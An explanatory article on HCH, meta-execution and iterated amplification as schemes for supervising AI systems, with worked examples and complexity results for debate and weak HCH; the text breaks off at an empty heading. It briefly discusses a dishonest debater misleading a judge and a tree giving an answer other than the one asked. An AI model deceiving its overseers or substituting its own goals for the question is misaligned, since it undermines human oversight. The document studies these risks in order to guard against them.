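# HCH and Meta-Execution: Agents Built from Copies That Consult One Another

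## The question-answering tree called HCH and what it is for

HCH is an imagined process for answering questions. A person works on a question for a short time and may ask copies of herself smaller questions, and those copies may consult further copies. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want), proposed HCH as a precise stand-in for the judgment a person would reach if she could think a question through properly. Nobody can build it as he describes it, because it requires perfect copies of a person. Researchers instead use it as a target for training methods that approximate it, and they argue about whether reaching that target would be any good.

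HCH is a response to the problem of supervising AI systems. Developers train many of these systems on human judgments. A person rates the system's answers, and training moves the system toward whatever she rated highly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observed that this can fail when the task is too complicated for a person to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) adds that modern systems are too fast and complex for people to inspect exhaustively how they reach their answers. For example, someone can rate a summary of a news story in fifteen minutes, but that is not enough time to judge whether a plan for investing $100,000 would do the most social good possible. The investment question is one of the sample tasks in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* by Ought, a research organisation that worked on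 Christiano's ideas.

Christiano proposes replacing the single judge with many people. One person cannot evaluate the investment plan in fifteen minutes, but a great many people with fifteen minutes each might, if they can split the work into pieces that one person can finish in that time. The hypothesis that hard thinking can be split this way is called factored cognition.

### Considered judgment

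Before HCH had its name, Christiano described nearly the same idea in *Implementing our considered judgment*. He imagines spending a few days on a question Q with all the normal tools (reasoning, programming, experiments, conversation) and an oracle, a function J on his computer. J immediately returns his considered judgment about any other question Q′, meaning whatever he would have written after a few days on Q′ with the same tools, including J.

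The definition is circular. Christiano makes it precise by letting R[Q, J] be the answer he gives to a question Q when he is free to call J, and R[J] the function that returns this answer for every Q. R[J] should be at least as good as J, since he can call J as often as he likes. If J = R[J], further reflection changes nothing, and he says that J reflects his considered judgment. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists if J's answers may be randomized, but there may be more than one.

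Chess shows what the circle can do. Asked whether White wins from some position, he goes through White's legal moves and asks J, for each, whether White wins the position that results. One yes is enough for a yes. Checkmates he recognises himself. Working back from the checkmates, the answers come out perfect at every position, though he never looks more than one move ahead. (He has to take care with positions that repeat, where a loop of questions could settle on any answer at all.)

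Few questions split so cleanly, and Christiano concedes that "How could I best get to the moon?" does not. For messy questions he relies on looser uses of J. He can consider every candidate in turn, so that finding the best design only requires reliably telling which of two designs is better. He can carry out one step of a long computation and ask J for the result of the rest. He can also first ask J how to approach the question.

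Christiano illustrates his main doubt with a four-year-old, who even with a J of her own would say nothing sensible about political economy and play terrible chess. He hopes, and thinks there is a good chance, that adults given a few days are past some threshold, because they know to ask how to proceed and have time to use the reply. Without such a threshold, he grants, the child's failure strongly suggests that adults would fail too, though their considered judgment might still be much wiser than they are.

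J is also limited by the facts available to its user. It cannot report the exact mass of Mars unless the user has the evidence or can collect it in a few days. Christiano is not very worried about this because he wants to use J in a machine that computes J("What should the machine do?") and then does it. If the machine lacks a fact, the right answer may be to run an experiment.

### From the oracle to the tree

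HCH replaces the oracle with an imitator. In Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), first published in January 2016, a person, H, has a machine that answers every question exactly as she would if she had that same machine. HCH is the process in which H answers questions with the machine's help. It can be drawn as a tree, with H at the top, the copies of her that she consults below her, and the copies they consult below them. Christiano calls HCH his best way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but says it has plenty of problems. In this original version, each copy answers one question and does not persist afterward. A later extension, Strong HCH, lets H resume a conversation with an earlier copy.

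Ought illustrates the tree with a multiplication, 351 × 5019, and gives 300 × 5019 as one subquestion. Here is one way to fill in the rest, if each copy is willing to do only a small step:

- What is 351 × 5019? H asks three questions and adds the replies: 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669.
  - What is 300 × 5019? This copy asks for 3 × 5019 and appends two zeros: 1,505,700.
    - What is 3 × 5019? This copy answers unaided: 15,057.
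  - What is 50 × 5019? This copy asks for 5 × 5019 and appends one zero: 250,950.
    - What is 5 × 5019? This copy answers unaided: 25,095.
  - What is 1 × 5019? This copy answers unaided: 5,019.

Six copies of H take part, and only the one at the top sees the number 351. The copy working on 3 × 5019 doesn't know what the product is for. If she swaps two digits and replies 15,075, the tree will return the wrong answer, 1,763,469, even if every other copy does her own step correctly.

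The definition of HCH does not guarantee that the tree ever stops. Richard Kennaway pointed this out in the comments under Christiano's post: if H responds to a question by asking the machine, her copy does the same, and so on. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that passing a question along unchanged creates an infinite chain of copies, none of which does any work. H can avoid this by answering what she can, splitting what she cannot, and passing along a note of how finely the question has already been divided. Kennaway was not much impressed, because he thought the machine would then only give H the answer she would have reached alone, but sooner. Even that would be very useful to someone who has to judge a large plan by this evening.

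Ought sets an explicit stopping point by limiting the total number of calls. Its formula is f(x, n) = H(x, H with limit n), where H receives the task x and may call further copies, who may call others, until the whole tree has used n calls. HCH is the limiting case with no bound on n. The finite version matters because Ought wants a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of answer, some finite amount of work is enough.

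### How large a tree, and what it might learn

How much could a bounded tree do? A commenter who writes as cousin_it put this to Christiano with figures attached: ten levels, ten questions per person, one day of thinking each. Counting the person at the top as the first level, the number of people is

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 10⁹ = (10¹⁰ − 1) / 9 = 1,111,111,111.

If each person works for one day, the total is 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about 3 million person-years with no days off. Nine-tenths of these people are on the bottom level and have nobody to consult.

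HCH assumes that every reply is instantaneous, so the time the rest of the tree takes doesn't count toward H's day. With real people, the whole tree would take ten days if everyone could send out all ten of her questions at once. If each question had to wait for the reply to the one before, all 1.1 billion days of work would have to be done in sequence. Ought prefers to pause the work at each subquestion and give the notes to a fresh worker when the reply arrives, because a person who waits for a reply gets extra time to think.

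Christiano guessed, in a reply to cousin_it, that such a tree's ability is in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity". He added that this depends on the human, that it is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic than he is. His guess also assumes that the copies can pass pointers, which are references to a message or to another copy that H can hand on unopened. It therefore applies to a stronger tree than the one-question, one-answer form.

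Cousin_it answered that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people at each level would do with their day. Christiano did not respond to this in the thread. The question is hard to dismiss. Three million person-years is an enormous amount of labour, so if the tree fails to reach general relativity, the likely reason is that nobody in it can keep enough of the subject in mind to know what to ask next. The guess includes no account of how anyone could do this, and it is weak evidence.

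### Versions that someone could build

Since perfect imitation is out of reach, Christiano defines three variants that use machinery people have or might have:

- HCHᴾ, for a prediction algorithm P, is P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.
- Max-HCHᴬ, for a reinforcement learning algorithm A (one that learns by trial and reward), is what A produces when it maximises the evaluation of a human who has consulted max-HCHᴬ.
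- HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ is a prediction market's forecast of what a human will say after consulting that same market.

Christiano insists that HCHᴾ is totally different from "P's prediction of HCH", although the two sound alike. A developer can score HCHᴾ by letting H consult the current predictor and comparing her answer with the forecast, but to score a prediction of HCH itself, the developer would need to know what HCH answers, which would require perfect copies that nobody has.

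HCHᴾ can be trained, but its target includes P's mistakes. If P gets 3 × 5019 wrong, H receives a bad number, and HCHᴾ is by definition a prediction of what H says after receiving it. A prediction of HCH would still aim at 1,761,669, the correct answer to the full multiplication problem. Christiano therefore expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to implement. Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, an earlier wording of his post, makes the same distinction for reinforcement learning. An algorithm that maximised the score HCH would give its output seems much more likely to choose good actions than max-HCHᴬ, but conventional training cannot use that score because nobody can supply it.

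Training a predictor in this self-referring way has a problem that Christiano had already worked through for J in *Implementing our considered judgment*. J keeps a log of questions and answers. It predicts the next answer 99% of the time, and the rest of the time a person works out an answer with J's help and adds it to the log. In Christiano's first attempt, the logged questions are random strings. Almost all of these are gibberish, so the predictor could be right on 99.999% of them and wrong on every question anyone cares about. He fixes this by having the predictor generate the practice questions from its own forecast of what people ask J while answering something else. The practice questions then resemble the real ones, as long as the forecast is good.

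By definition, the variants cannot be more capable than the predictor, learner or market inside them. Christiano does not know whether they can match it. His intuition in the 2018 text is that max-HCHᴬ probably can, and that HCHᴾ and HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ probably can't. The earlier Arbital wording called those two only "much dicier".

Christiano is equally unsure whether they would remain faithful, meaning that they would give answers H's considered judgment endorses. If H guards against bad advice by refusing to act on anything she can't understand, she is more likely to get answers that reflect her interests, but she gives up some of the system's ability. For Christiano, the question is whether a prudent H can have a system that is both faithful and capable.

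### Amplification and distillation

HCHᴾ suggests a way to improve a model in rounds. Each round starts with amplification, which organises many copies of an agent to get more able behaviour, for instance by letting H split a question among copies of the current model. Distillation then trains a single model to produce directly what the organised copies produced, using far less computation. The new model supplies the copies for the next round. Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that used search to improve on its own network's moves and then trained the network on the results. Christiano and Amodei, writing for OpenAI, present the method as a way for people to supervise indirectly what they can neither do nor judge themselves. In Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable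 account of his views, amplification adds more ability than distillation loses, so each new model is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the team that checks it. Zhu also lists as an open question how to raise ability this way without introducing misaligned behaviour. In its simplest form, the loop would approach HCH if distillation lost nothing.

### Three readings of HCH

In *Epistemology of HCH*, Adam Shimi argues that discussions of HCH often go wrong because people are asking different things of it. The question "what can HCH do?" may be about the power of the scheme, a particular human's tree, alignment or the resources it needs. He first rules out treating HCH as an explanation of a natural phenomenon, since nobody has examples of enlightened judgment to test it against.

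HCH can be read as an ideal of judgment that makes some fuzzy intuitions precise, such as that an enlightened judgment should draw on many perspectives and should not change without new information. The test of this reading is whether HCH fits those intuitions in clear cases. Shimi gives a case where it may not, adapting an argument that Joe Collman made about debate (the procedure in which two AI systems argue before a judge). Suppose H is an altruist and someone asks her a narrow question. She might decide that the best use of her reply is to give a cure for a cancer, which would make the world better off but leave the question unanswered.

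Shimi also treats HCH as an intermediate scheme, partway between an ideal and an engineering plan. A researcher who takes this view assumes that HCH is worth having and asks how closely a real system can approximate it, and whether doing so would take too many resources. Shimi places Ought's experiments in this category and warns against judging them as tests of whether HCH is aligned, since they start from the assumption that it is. He contrasts HCH with coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that defines what someone truly wants as what she would want if she had all the facts, time to consider every option, and enough self-knowledge to catch her own biases. HCH gives a builder a structure to copy, which that definition lacks. But someone has to argue that HCH has good properties, whereas extrapolated volition has them by definition.

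Treating HCH as a model of computation lets theorists prove things about it. They replace H with a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) or an oracle with stated properties, then prove what the tree can compute and what resources it needs. Because this replaces the person, the theorems apply to people only to the extent that people resemble the machine or oracle. Christiano's arguments depend on an H who is "cooperative", "intelligent" and "reasonable", and Shimi suspects that formalising those words is as hard as formalising good judgment.

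These readings leave three questions for the evidence, and an answer to one does not settle the others.

The tree has to be as capable as the systems it is meant to guide. If it falls short, adding more copies of H may not fix the problem, because each copy starts out knowing only what H knows. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts about the universe that people have not learned.

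Even if each copy means well and does her own step properly, the tree may not be faithful to H, because the answer at the top may be one that H would reject on reflection.

Someone checking HCH's answers may be unable to reproduce the reasoning behind them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that oversight has to stay reliable even then. The H who reported 1,761,669 was in roughly that position, because she saw only three numbers and added them.

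## How meta-execution builds an agent from copies of an agent

In the multiplication tree, each copy of H received her numbers written out in full. That works for 351 and 5019, but nobody could read a list of a million numbers in fifteen minutes or copy it into a question. Meta-execution is Christiano's answer to this problem, and it also turns a tree that answers questions into an agent that acts. Ought starts with a single worker who has fifteen minutes and adds one feature at a time to build up to meta-execution.

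### From one worker to a tree

If the procedure calls H only once, it is f(x, n) = H(x). H receives the task x, works for fifteen minutes and hands in whatever she has, so she can only solve tasks she can finish in that time.

Other workers can take over from her in sequence. Each receives the task, the number of calls left and the previous worker's partial answer. For three workers the formula is

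f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost worker goes first, starting from a blank note and knowing that two more will follow her. Workers in such a sequence can keep sketching and revising for as long as there are more of them, provided that each has time to read the notes she inherits and write her own. Even good notes are useless to the next worker if they take an hour to read.

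Recursion, as in HCH, lets a worker send out subquestions, so two copies can work on different parts of a task without reading each other's notes. To keep the tree finite, H gives each subquestion part of her budget. The reply includes how much was used, and that amount is deducted from her budget. If every call uses some of the budget, a copy who passes her question along unchanged can't start an endless chain.

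### Pointers to data

H can replace part of a question with a pointer by putting that part in brackets. If H asks "What is [300] × [5019]?", the next copy sees "What is #1 × #2?". She can open either pointer, or use both in a question of her own without learning what they contain. The numbering is local, so another copy may see the same message under a different number.

Pointers let a worker who can read only a little at a time handle a large object. H can receive a book as its first few sentences plus a pointer to the rest, and summarise it by reading a little and sending the remainder to another worker. Ought notes that recursion with pointers is enough, in principle, to run any computer program, because each worker can carry out one step of a Turing machine while looking only at the current square of its tape.

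### Pointers to copies: Strong HCH

In Weak HCH, if a reply is unclear, H has to start a new copy, repeat the question, paste in the reply and ask what it meant. In Strong HCH, H can ask the copy who wrote the reply. H first creates a copy who has seen nothing and receives @1, a pointer to that copy. H then sends a message to @1 and gets back a reply and a second pointer, @2, which refers to the same copy as of just after she replied.

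H can still use both pointers, but only a copy reached through @2 remembers the first exchange. She can therefore ask @2 two different follow-up questions without either affecting the answer to the other. She can also send @2 to someone else. For example, a copy working on the second chapter of a novel can ask a copy who has read the first chapter who a character is, without having to read that chapter.

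### Meta-execution: the parts

Meta-execution starts with an agent, A, that competently pursues some values. A may be H or, in later rounds of training, a model that stands in for her. The aim is to use many copies of A to build a more powerful agent, Meta(A), with the same values.

The basic object is a message, which consists of text and pointers to other messages or to agents. A list, a book or a plan is a tree of such messages. Each run begins with a message that asks what should be done, and spelled out it is: "What should an agent in state #1 do after receiving input #2?" The state is whatever the agent has kept from earlier, and the input is what has just arrived. A copy of A receives this message and can do four things:

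- Look: open a pointer and see the message behind it.
- Spawn: create a new copy and get a pointer to her.
- Send: send a message to a copy and see her reply.
- Reply: end her own work by answering whoever asked.

She picks an operation, sees the result and picks again, until she replies. Christiano wrote a code repository, *alba*, to make the design precise. In it, the operations are short typed commands. The command "ask" creates a copy and sends her a question in one step. A person can sit at the keyboard and play one of the copies. Christiano describes the system as theoretical, with "deal-breaking problems" that would keep it from being aligned if anyone used it with powerful AI.

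Messages and agents never change. When a copy sorts a list, it produces a new list, and the old pointer still refers to the unsorted one.

Each run also has a budget, for which Christiano suggests roughly 10⁹ operations. Looking uses one operation, and so does sending a message. A copy who sends a message must also give the recipient some of her remaining budget, and the recipient may return what she doesn't use. A copy with no budget left must reply at once, though she may reply with an error message to ask for more. Christiano doesn't say that spawning or replying uses any operations, so the run below counts none for either.

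### A complete run

Suppose an agent built this way is asked for the smallest number in the list 8, 3, 9, 5. The list is a chain of messages, each with pointers to its first element and to the remaining elements. Copy 1 starts with a budget of 20. Each numbered step uses one operation, and the last column shows the acting copy's remaining budget after that step.

| Step | What happens | Budget left |
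|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copy 1 looks at the input: "Report the smallest number in #3." | 19 |
| 2 | Copy 1 spawns copy 2, asks her for the smallest number in #3 and hands over 15. | 3 |
| 3 | Copy 2 looks at the list: a first element and three remaining. | 14 |
| 4 | Copy 2 spawns copy 3, asks about the remaining three and hands over 10. | 3 |
| 5 | Copy 3 looks at her list: a first element and two remaining. | 9 |
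| 6 | Copy 3 spawns copy 4, asks about the remaining two and hands over 6. | 2 |
| 7 | Copy 4 looks at her list: a first element and one remaining. | 5 |
| 8 | Copy 4 spawns copy 5, asks about the remaining one and hands over 2. | 2 |
| 9 | Copy 5 looks at her list: one element, nothing after it. | 1 |
| | Copy 5 replies with the pointer to that element and returns 1. | |
| 10 | Copy 4, now holding 3, looks at her first element: 9. | 2 |
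| 11 | Copy 4 looks at copy 5's answer: 5. | 1 |
| | Copy 4 replies with the pointer to 5 and returns 1. | |
| 12 | Copy 3, now holding 3, looks at her first element: 3. | 2 |
| 13 | Copy 3 looks at copy 4's answer: 5. | 1 |
| | Copy 3 replies with the pointer to 3 and returns 1. | |
| 14 | Copy 2, now holding 4, looks at her first element: 8. | 3 |
| 15 | Copy 2 looks at copy 3's answer: 3. | 2 |
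| | Copy 2 replies with the pointer to 3 and returns 2. | |
| | Copy 1, now holding 5, replies: "Output #4 and stay in state #1." | 5 |

The run uses 15 operations and leaves 5 unused. Copy 1 never sees a number. She puts the pointer from copy 2 and the pointer to the old state into her reply without opening either. Copy 5 doesn't see a number either, since the only element in a list of one must be the smallest.

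For a list of n items, the same method takes 4n − 1 operations. A million items would take 3,999,999, well within a budget of 10⁹, and no copy would see more than two of the numbers. The chain of copies would be a million deep, but storing the list as nested halves would reduce the depth to about twenty.

If copy 4 had handed over nothing at step 8, copy 5 would have had to reply without looking at her list. Copy 4 would then have received a request for more budget instead of a number, and would have had to notice the difference.

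### Turning the reply into an action

Copy 1 replies in ordinary language, and a program has to turn that reply into something the agent does. In Christiano's design, the program does this by sending the copies more questions, first "What string should the agent output?" and then "And what state should the agent end up in?"

The answer to the first question is again a message, so the program asks for the string's first character and then for the rest of the string. For each character, it asks for the ASCII code, the number that represents the character in a computer. It can ask whether that number is zero and whether it is even or odd. The code for "3" is 51. If the program also asks each time for half the number, rounded down, it goes through 51, 25, 12, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Identifying this single digit takes seven questions about zero and six about even or odd.

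This procedure is tedious so that the program only has to recognise "yes" and "no". If a copy replies with anything else, the program asks again. The program stores the new state without parsing it, because a state is just a message. When the next input arrives, the program starts the next run by putting the stored state and the new input into the same opening question.

### Copies that decide what a copy would do

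Plain recursion would have started this run with copy 2 and the question about the list. Meta-execution starts one step earlier, with a question about what an agent should do. In *What does meta-execution without indirection look like*, Donovan asked Christiano's readers what this extra step is for, and guessed that recursion and pointers mainly provide the ability while the extra level mainly provides security. Ought partly agrees, explaining that if seeing some input would cause H to malfunction, a tree of copies may be able to analyse it in pieces so that no copy has to see all of it.

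In Ought's version, the extra level applies to every choice anyone makes, though in the run above it added two operations and looks like a formality. Let M be the machinery of the tree, so that MH is a tree in which H picks each action. Now replace H with a procedure X. Whenever X has to pick an action, it writes a new question, which asks what to do in the situation behind pointer #1, and gives this question to a separate tree, MH. The result is MMH. H still does all the thinking, but she now chooses steps in a tree whose answer is a single step in another tree.

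Just before step 11, copy 4 can see that her first element is 9 and that copy 5's answer is still unopened. In MMH, the members of a fresh tree receive only a pointer to this situation, which opens into something like "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Word #2 opens into a first letter and some further letters. Together, the members have to work out that the question is about a smallest number, that one number is open, and that the next action is to open the other. The run contains twenty actions, counting the five replies. If each action needed a tree of only 15 operations, choosing them all would take 300 operations, and a tree whose members read letter by letter would need far more than 15.

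Christiano implements amplification as Meta(HCH(A)). The result is itself an agent, so a builder can add further levels by putting it in A's place and repeating the construction.

One reason to accept this extra work is that H's choices become reusable. A program can save every choice she makes and repeat it whenever the same situation comes up. In the run above, copies 2, 3, 4 and 5 all start from the same question with an unopened list, so one saved choice (look at the list) covers all four. Counted this way, the twenty actions need only thirteen fresh decisions from H. Six of the thirteen come after a copy has opened a number. A saved choice between 9 and 5 doesn't cover 8 and 3, so any new pair of numbers needs another call to H. With the extra level, the numbers arrive as digits behind pointers, and saved steps for comparing digits also cover pairs that H has never seen. Ought's *Networks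 of Workspaces* states more generally that without meta-execution, saved answers can never fully automate the response to a new context.

Saved answers matter much more when a tree keeps returning to the same subquestions. Christiano sketched how a tree might find the meaning of a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. A copy splits the words into two phrases in every possible way, asks for the plausible meanings of each phrase, and then asks which meanings fit together. If copies repeat this down to single words, they produce 3¹⁹ questions about what a phrase means, or about 1.16 billion. The sentence contains at most 210 different phrases, so with saved answers H would have to handle at most 210 of those questions. Saved answers don't help the tree find a meaning it would otherwise miss. The sentence also had a second, more idiomatic sense, and Christiano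 wasn't sure the tree could find it without searching a very large database for similar usage.

Budgets make it harder to reuse H's saved choices. Ought's *Patchwork*, a working prototype in Python, treats H as a pure function, meaning that she always takes the same action in the same situation, and it saves her choices on that assumption. Because it has no budgets, the saved choices could trigger one another forever, so the programmers added a check for such loops. Budgets that shrink at every step would make the check unnecessary, but then most repeated situations would no longer look the same. Copies 2, 3 and 4 start with 15, 10 and 6 operations, and a program that compares their situations exactly would treat them as three different cases. One remedy is to show H only the nearest power of ten, so that all three copies see 10. Another is to put the budget behind a pointer, so that H sees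 it only when she asks.

### Why nothing in the tree may change

Meta-execution is purely functional, meaning its computations produce new data and never alter old data. Christiano compares the model to Lisp, a programming language built largely around functions and lists. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes Affable, the Haskell program that succeeded Patchwork, as effectively an interpreter for a simple functional language.

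Many other designs can compute the same things, but Christiano argues for this one because it requires the copies to understand less. Suppose copy 3 could delete numbers from the list while she searched it. Whether she should do so depends on who else holds a pointer to the list and what they expect to find there, and she can't see either. Every ordinary program has its own conventions about which parts of memory may change and when. In a tree made of copies of A, A would have to know those conventions from the start, and they would have to suit every task the tree might face.

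When nothing changes, one instruction covers every case. Ought words it as "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." A copy doesn't need to know how anyone will use a message, only what reply would be accurate and helpful to the agent that asked. Christiano thinks there isn't much room to vary the scheme without making it uglier, and he invites others to propose something as natural. This is a good argument from simplicity, but an instruction that is easy to state may still be hard for copies to follow when they don't know what the question is for.

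The outside world doesn't stay fixed in this way. If two copies talk to the same user, each changes the situation for the other. Ought suggests a special pointer that can't be copied and works only once. When H sends a message through it, the reply includes a new pointer for the next message. In the alternative, which resembles meta-execution, the top of the tree receives a pointer to everything observed so far, returns one action, and starts again from the beginning when something new happens.

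### What goes wrong with people

A program can save a model's state and restart the model from it any number of times, but no one can return a person to the state she was in before she read a question. With human workers, @1 and @2 therefore can't both exist. The nearest substitute is to save a worker's written workspace and give it to someone else, which loses everything she had in mind but didn't write down. Ought accepts this loss because workers can leave notes.

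It is also a problem if the clock runs while H waits for a reply, because the whole tree then has to finish within her fifteen minutes, which defeats its purpose. She could write down in advance how to combine the replies ("add the three numbers") and leave, but then she can't read a surprising reply and ask something new. Ought prefers to have a fresh worker take over from H's notes, which avoids both problems but loses anything H remembered and didn't write down.

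In a tree of people, a worker's answer is also final, so anyone who relies on it inherits her mistakes. *Networks of Workspaces*, Ought's plan for a system people could use, therefore allows the edits that Christiano's design rules out. Every workspace stays open after its first answer, and a later worker can make a small improvement or pass. If she changes an answer, the program marks the workspaces that depend on it as stale, and someone looks at them again. The plan leaves out conversations with earlier copies, partly because they conflict with edits and partly because a worker with so little time can't build up much worth returning to.

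Ought's plan also postpones meta-execution. Until there is a large stock of saved choices, every ordinary action requires a lot of work deciding which action to take. That work runs through the basic tree, so the tree has to run smoothly first. Postponing meta-execution looks sensible and loses little, since the extra level can be added to a working tree later. But it means the plan tests recursion and pointers well before it tests the part that makes meta-execution distinctive.

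### Letting the copies inspect the tree

The tree as a whole may go wrong even if every copy responds reasonably to what she sees, because no copy sees all of it. Ought proposes a command that turns the tree built so far into a data structure that H can point to. She can then ask a new copy whether anything in it looks wrong. If the structure includes the copies above her, she can also find out why her question was asked. For example, a copy asked for a length could check the part of the tree above her to see which unit would be most useful, without asking her parent.

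The "reflect" command in Christiano's code only gives a copy a pointer to herself, which she can include in a message. Patchwork lets workers inspect trees of workspaces but doesn't record which pointers a worker opened. In the run above, an inspector could see that copy 3 answered 3, but not whether she looked at copy 4's number first or guessed.

A large tree is too big for any copy to read, so the copies also have to split the task of inspecting it. That may be hard for the same reason the original task was hard. Ought expresses this worry in terms of two measurable sizes, the size at which a tree starts to need inspection and the size at which a tree can carry one out. If the second is larger, the tree will start to fail before it can inspect itself.

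### Whether H still adds anything

One reader of Christiano's proposal objected that Strong HCH may leave H with nothing to do. Suppose several rounds of training have produced a model, Aₖ, that is more capable than H, and H uses it to produce the answers that will train the next model, Aₖ₊₁. In Weak HCH, H has a reason to split the question, because passing it on whole gets her only Aₖ's own answer. In Strong HCH, she can tell the same copy of Aₖ to continue as many times as her budget allows. The copy may get further each time, even though H never splits the question. Aₖ is then simply supervising its successor, with the advantage of more time to think. The objector granted that this might also work, but not because of factored cognition.

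In meta-execution, strictly defined, every participant is a copy of A, including the one who receives the opening question, so there is no weaker manager to make redundant. The objection applies most directly to a different arrangement that Christiano also describes, in which H spends an hour on a problem and consults A thousands of times. But the difficulty remains without H, because copy 1 could have used her whole budget on a single long conversation with copy 2, and none of the four operations would have prevented it.

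A system for people could leave such conversations out because people with fifteen minutes can't build up much state, but a model can keep adding to a conversation for far longer. H could follow a rule against them, as the objector suggested, but she would give up some of the tree's ability in order to keep the work divided. The objection therefore seems right that Strong HCH would involve a trade-off between ability and security, rather than being a plain improvement on the weak form. The messages in a long conversation do stay on record, and other copies can open them one at a time. But they will be harder to check than copy 4's comparison of 9 with 5, because the two-hundredth message makes sense only to someone who has read the previous 199.

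## Mathematical models of what the tree could compute

Weak and Strong HCH differ in how much they can compute. To measure the difference, theorists replace H with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that on a question of n characters it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n³. The class P consists of the yes-or-no problems that a program of this kind can solve alone, including whether a number is prime. Theorists then ask which problems the whole tree can solve when every copy of H is such a program.

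Problems are usually considered feasible if they can be solved in polynomial time, because exponential functions grow so quickly. For n = 100, n³ is a million and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the tree could only solve problems in P, it would save H some time but would not let her solve a harder class of problems.

### Debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the judge in debate in the same way. A judge who works alone can answer the questions in P. If she only has to check a solution that someone else has found, she can answer the questions in NP, where every yes answer has a proof that she can check in polynomial time. For example, a huge sudoku grid may take extremely long to fill in, but a finished one is quick to check.

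Now let Alice make a statement x in favour of yes, and let Bob reply with a statement y in favour of no. If both play perfectly, the judge H says yes to the question q exactly when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

which means that Alice has some statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there is") or ∀ ("for every"). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because a textbook theorem already turns every PSPACE problem into a formula of this alternating form. Alice chooses the values after each ∃ and Bob chooses those after each ∀, so Alice can force a win exactly when the formula is true.

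Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show why so few turns are enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and she claims four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges 12 to 15. She then claims one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, so she has to name the prime, and she picks 15. H notices that 15 = 3 × 5, and Alice loses. H has only added small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. A hundred rounds would be enough for the primes below 2¹⁰⁰.

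The same halving can settle a dispute about a simulation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, as long as the simulation is deterministic. If each step involves chance, a dishonest Alice can choose outcomes that look plausible one at a time but together produce a result that would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues leave open how to design a natural debate for such cases.

The judge doesn't have to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down the value at every gate of a circuit that computes the answer. The other points to a gate whose value he says is wrong. To find and check that gate in a circuit of s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Both debaters have unlimited computing power in this model, so the result limits only the judge's work.

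Irving and colleagues connect debate to HCH through a second definition of PSPACE, as the class of problems that recursion of polynomial depth can solve. Amplification is this kind of recursion. A computer can search such a tree one branch at a time, remembering only the copies between the top and its current position, so it needs little memory even if the tree is exponentially large. Debate can still be much shallower than amplification. Finding the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs takes ten levels in a tree but only two statements in a debate, where Alice names a destination and loses if Bob can name a better one.

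### Weak HCH reaches EXP

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger applied the same test to HCH and several other proposals for training AI systems. He assumes that H runs in polynomial time, that she can consult the model M during training, and that training is perfect, so that M answers exactly as H would with M's help. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has a strategy that makes this perfect M answer correctly. H could then trust even answers she couldn't verify herself, if she knew that training had succeeded. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than Hubinger shows.

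His first proof shows that Weak HCH accesses at least PSPACE. It starts with a Turing machine that solves a given PSPACE problem on a tape of polynomial length. The top copy of H writes out the starting state and the whole tape and sends them to a second copy. The second copy carries out one step of the machine and sends the new state and tape to a third, and so on. When the machine halts, the last copy answers yes or no, and each copy above it passes the answer up. No copy has much to write, because the tape is short. The chain may be exponentially long, but the definition of HCH allows that.

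Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raises the result to EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. A computation that long can fill an exponentially long tape, which no copy could write out. The copies therefore never send the tape. They ask about one square at a time, using two kinds of question:

- After step i, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?
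- After step i, what symbol is j squares from the head?

A copy answers a question about the state by asking for the state and symbol after step i − 1 and for the symbols on either side of the head. These facts determine what the machine does next. To answer a question about another square, she asks for the earlier state and symbol, works out which way the head moved, and asks what was on that square one step earlier. If the head was on the square, she works out what the machine just wrote there. (Hubinger's rule, as written, returns the old symbol in this case, but the error is easy to fix.) At step 0 she can read the symbol off the original problem, which every question includes. The step numbers may be enormous, but they are short to write, since even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only 302 digits.

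The proof limits the work each copy does but not the number of copies. Finding the machine's state after ten steps may take as many as 13,859 copies, because many of them ask the same questions. At this rate of growth, a billion copies could compute fewer than thirty steps. If the tree saves its answers, ten steps require at most 121 different questions, and a billion copies would be enough for about 31,600 steps, which an ordinary processor could run in a small fraction of a second.

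Weak HCH can't go beyond EXP in this model, provided that no question leads back to itself. If every question has polynomial length, there are only exponentially many different questions. An ordinary computer could work out each answer once, store it for reuse, and finish in exponential time. This is consistent with the earlier match between recursion and PSPACE, because the trees in the EXP proof are exponentially deep.

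### Pointers and Strong HCH

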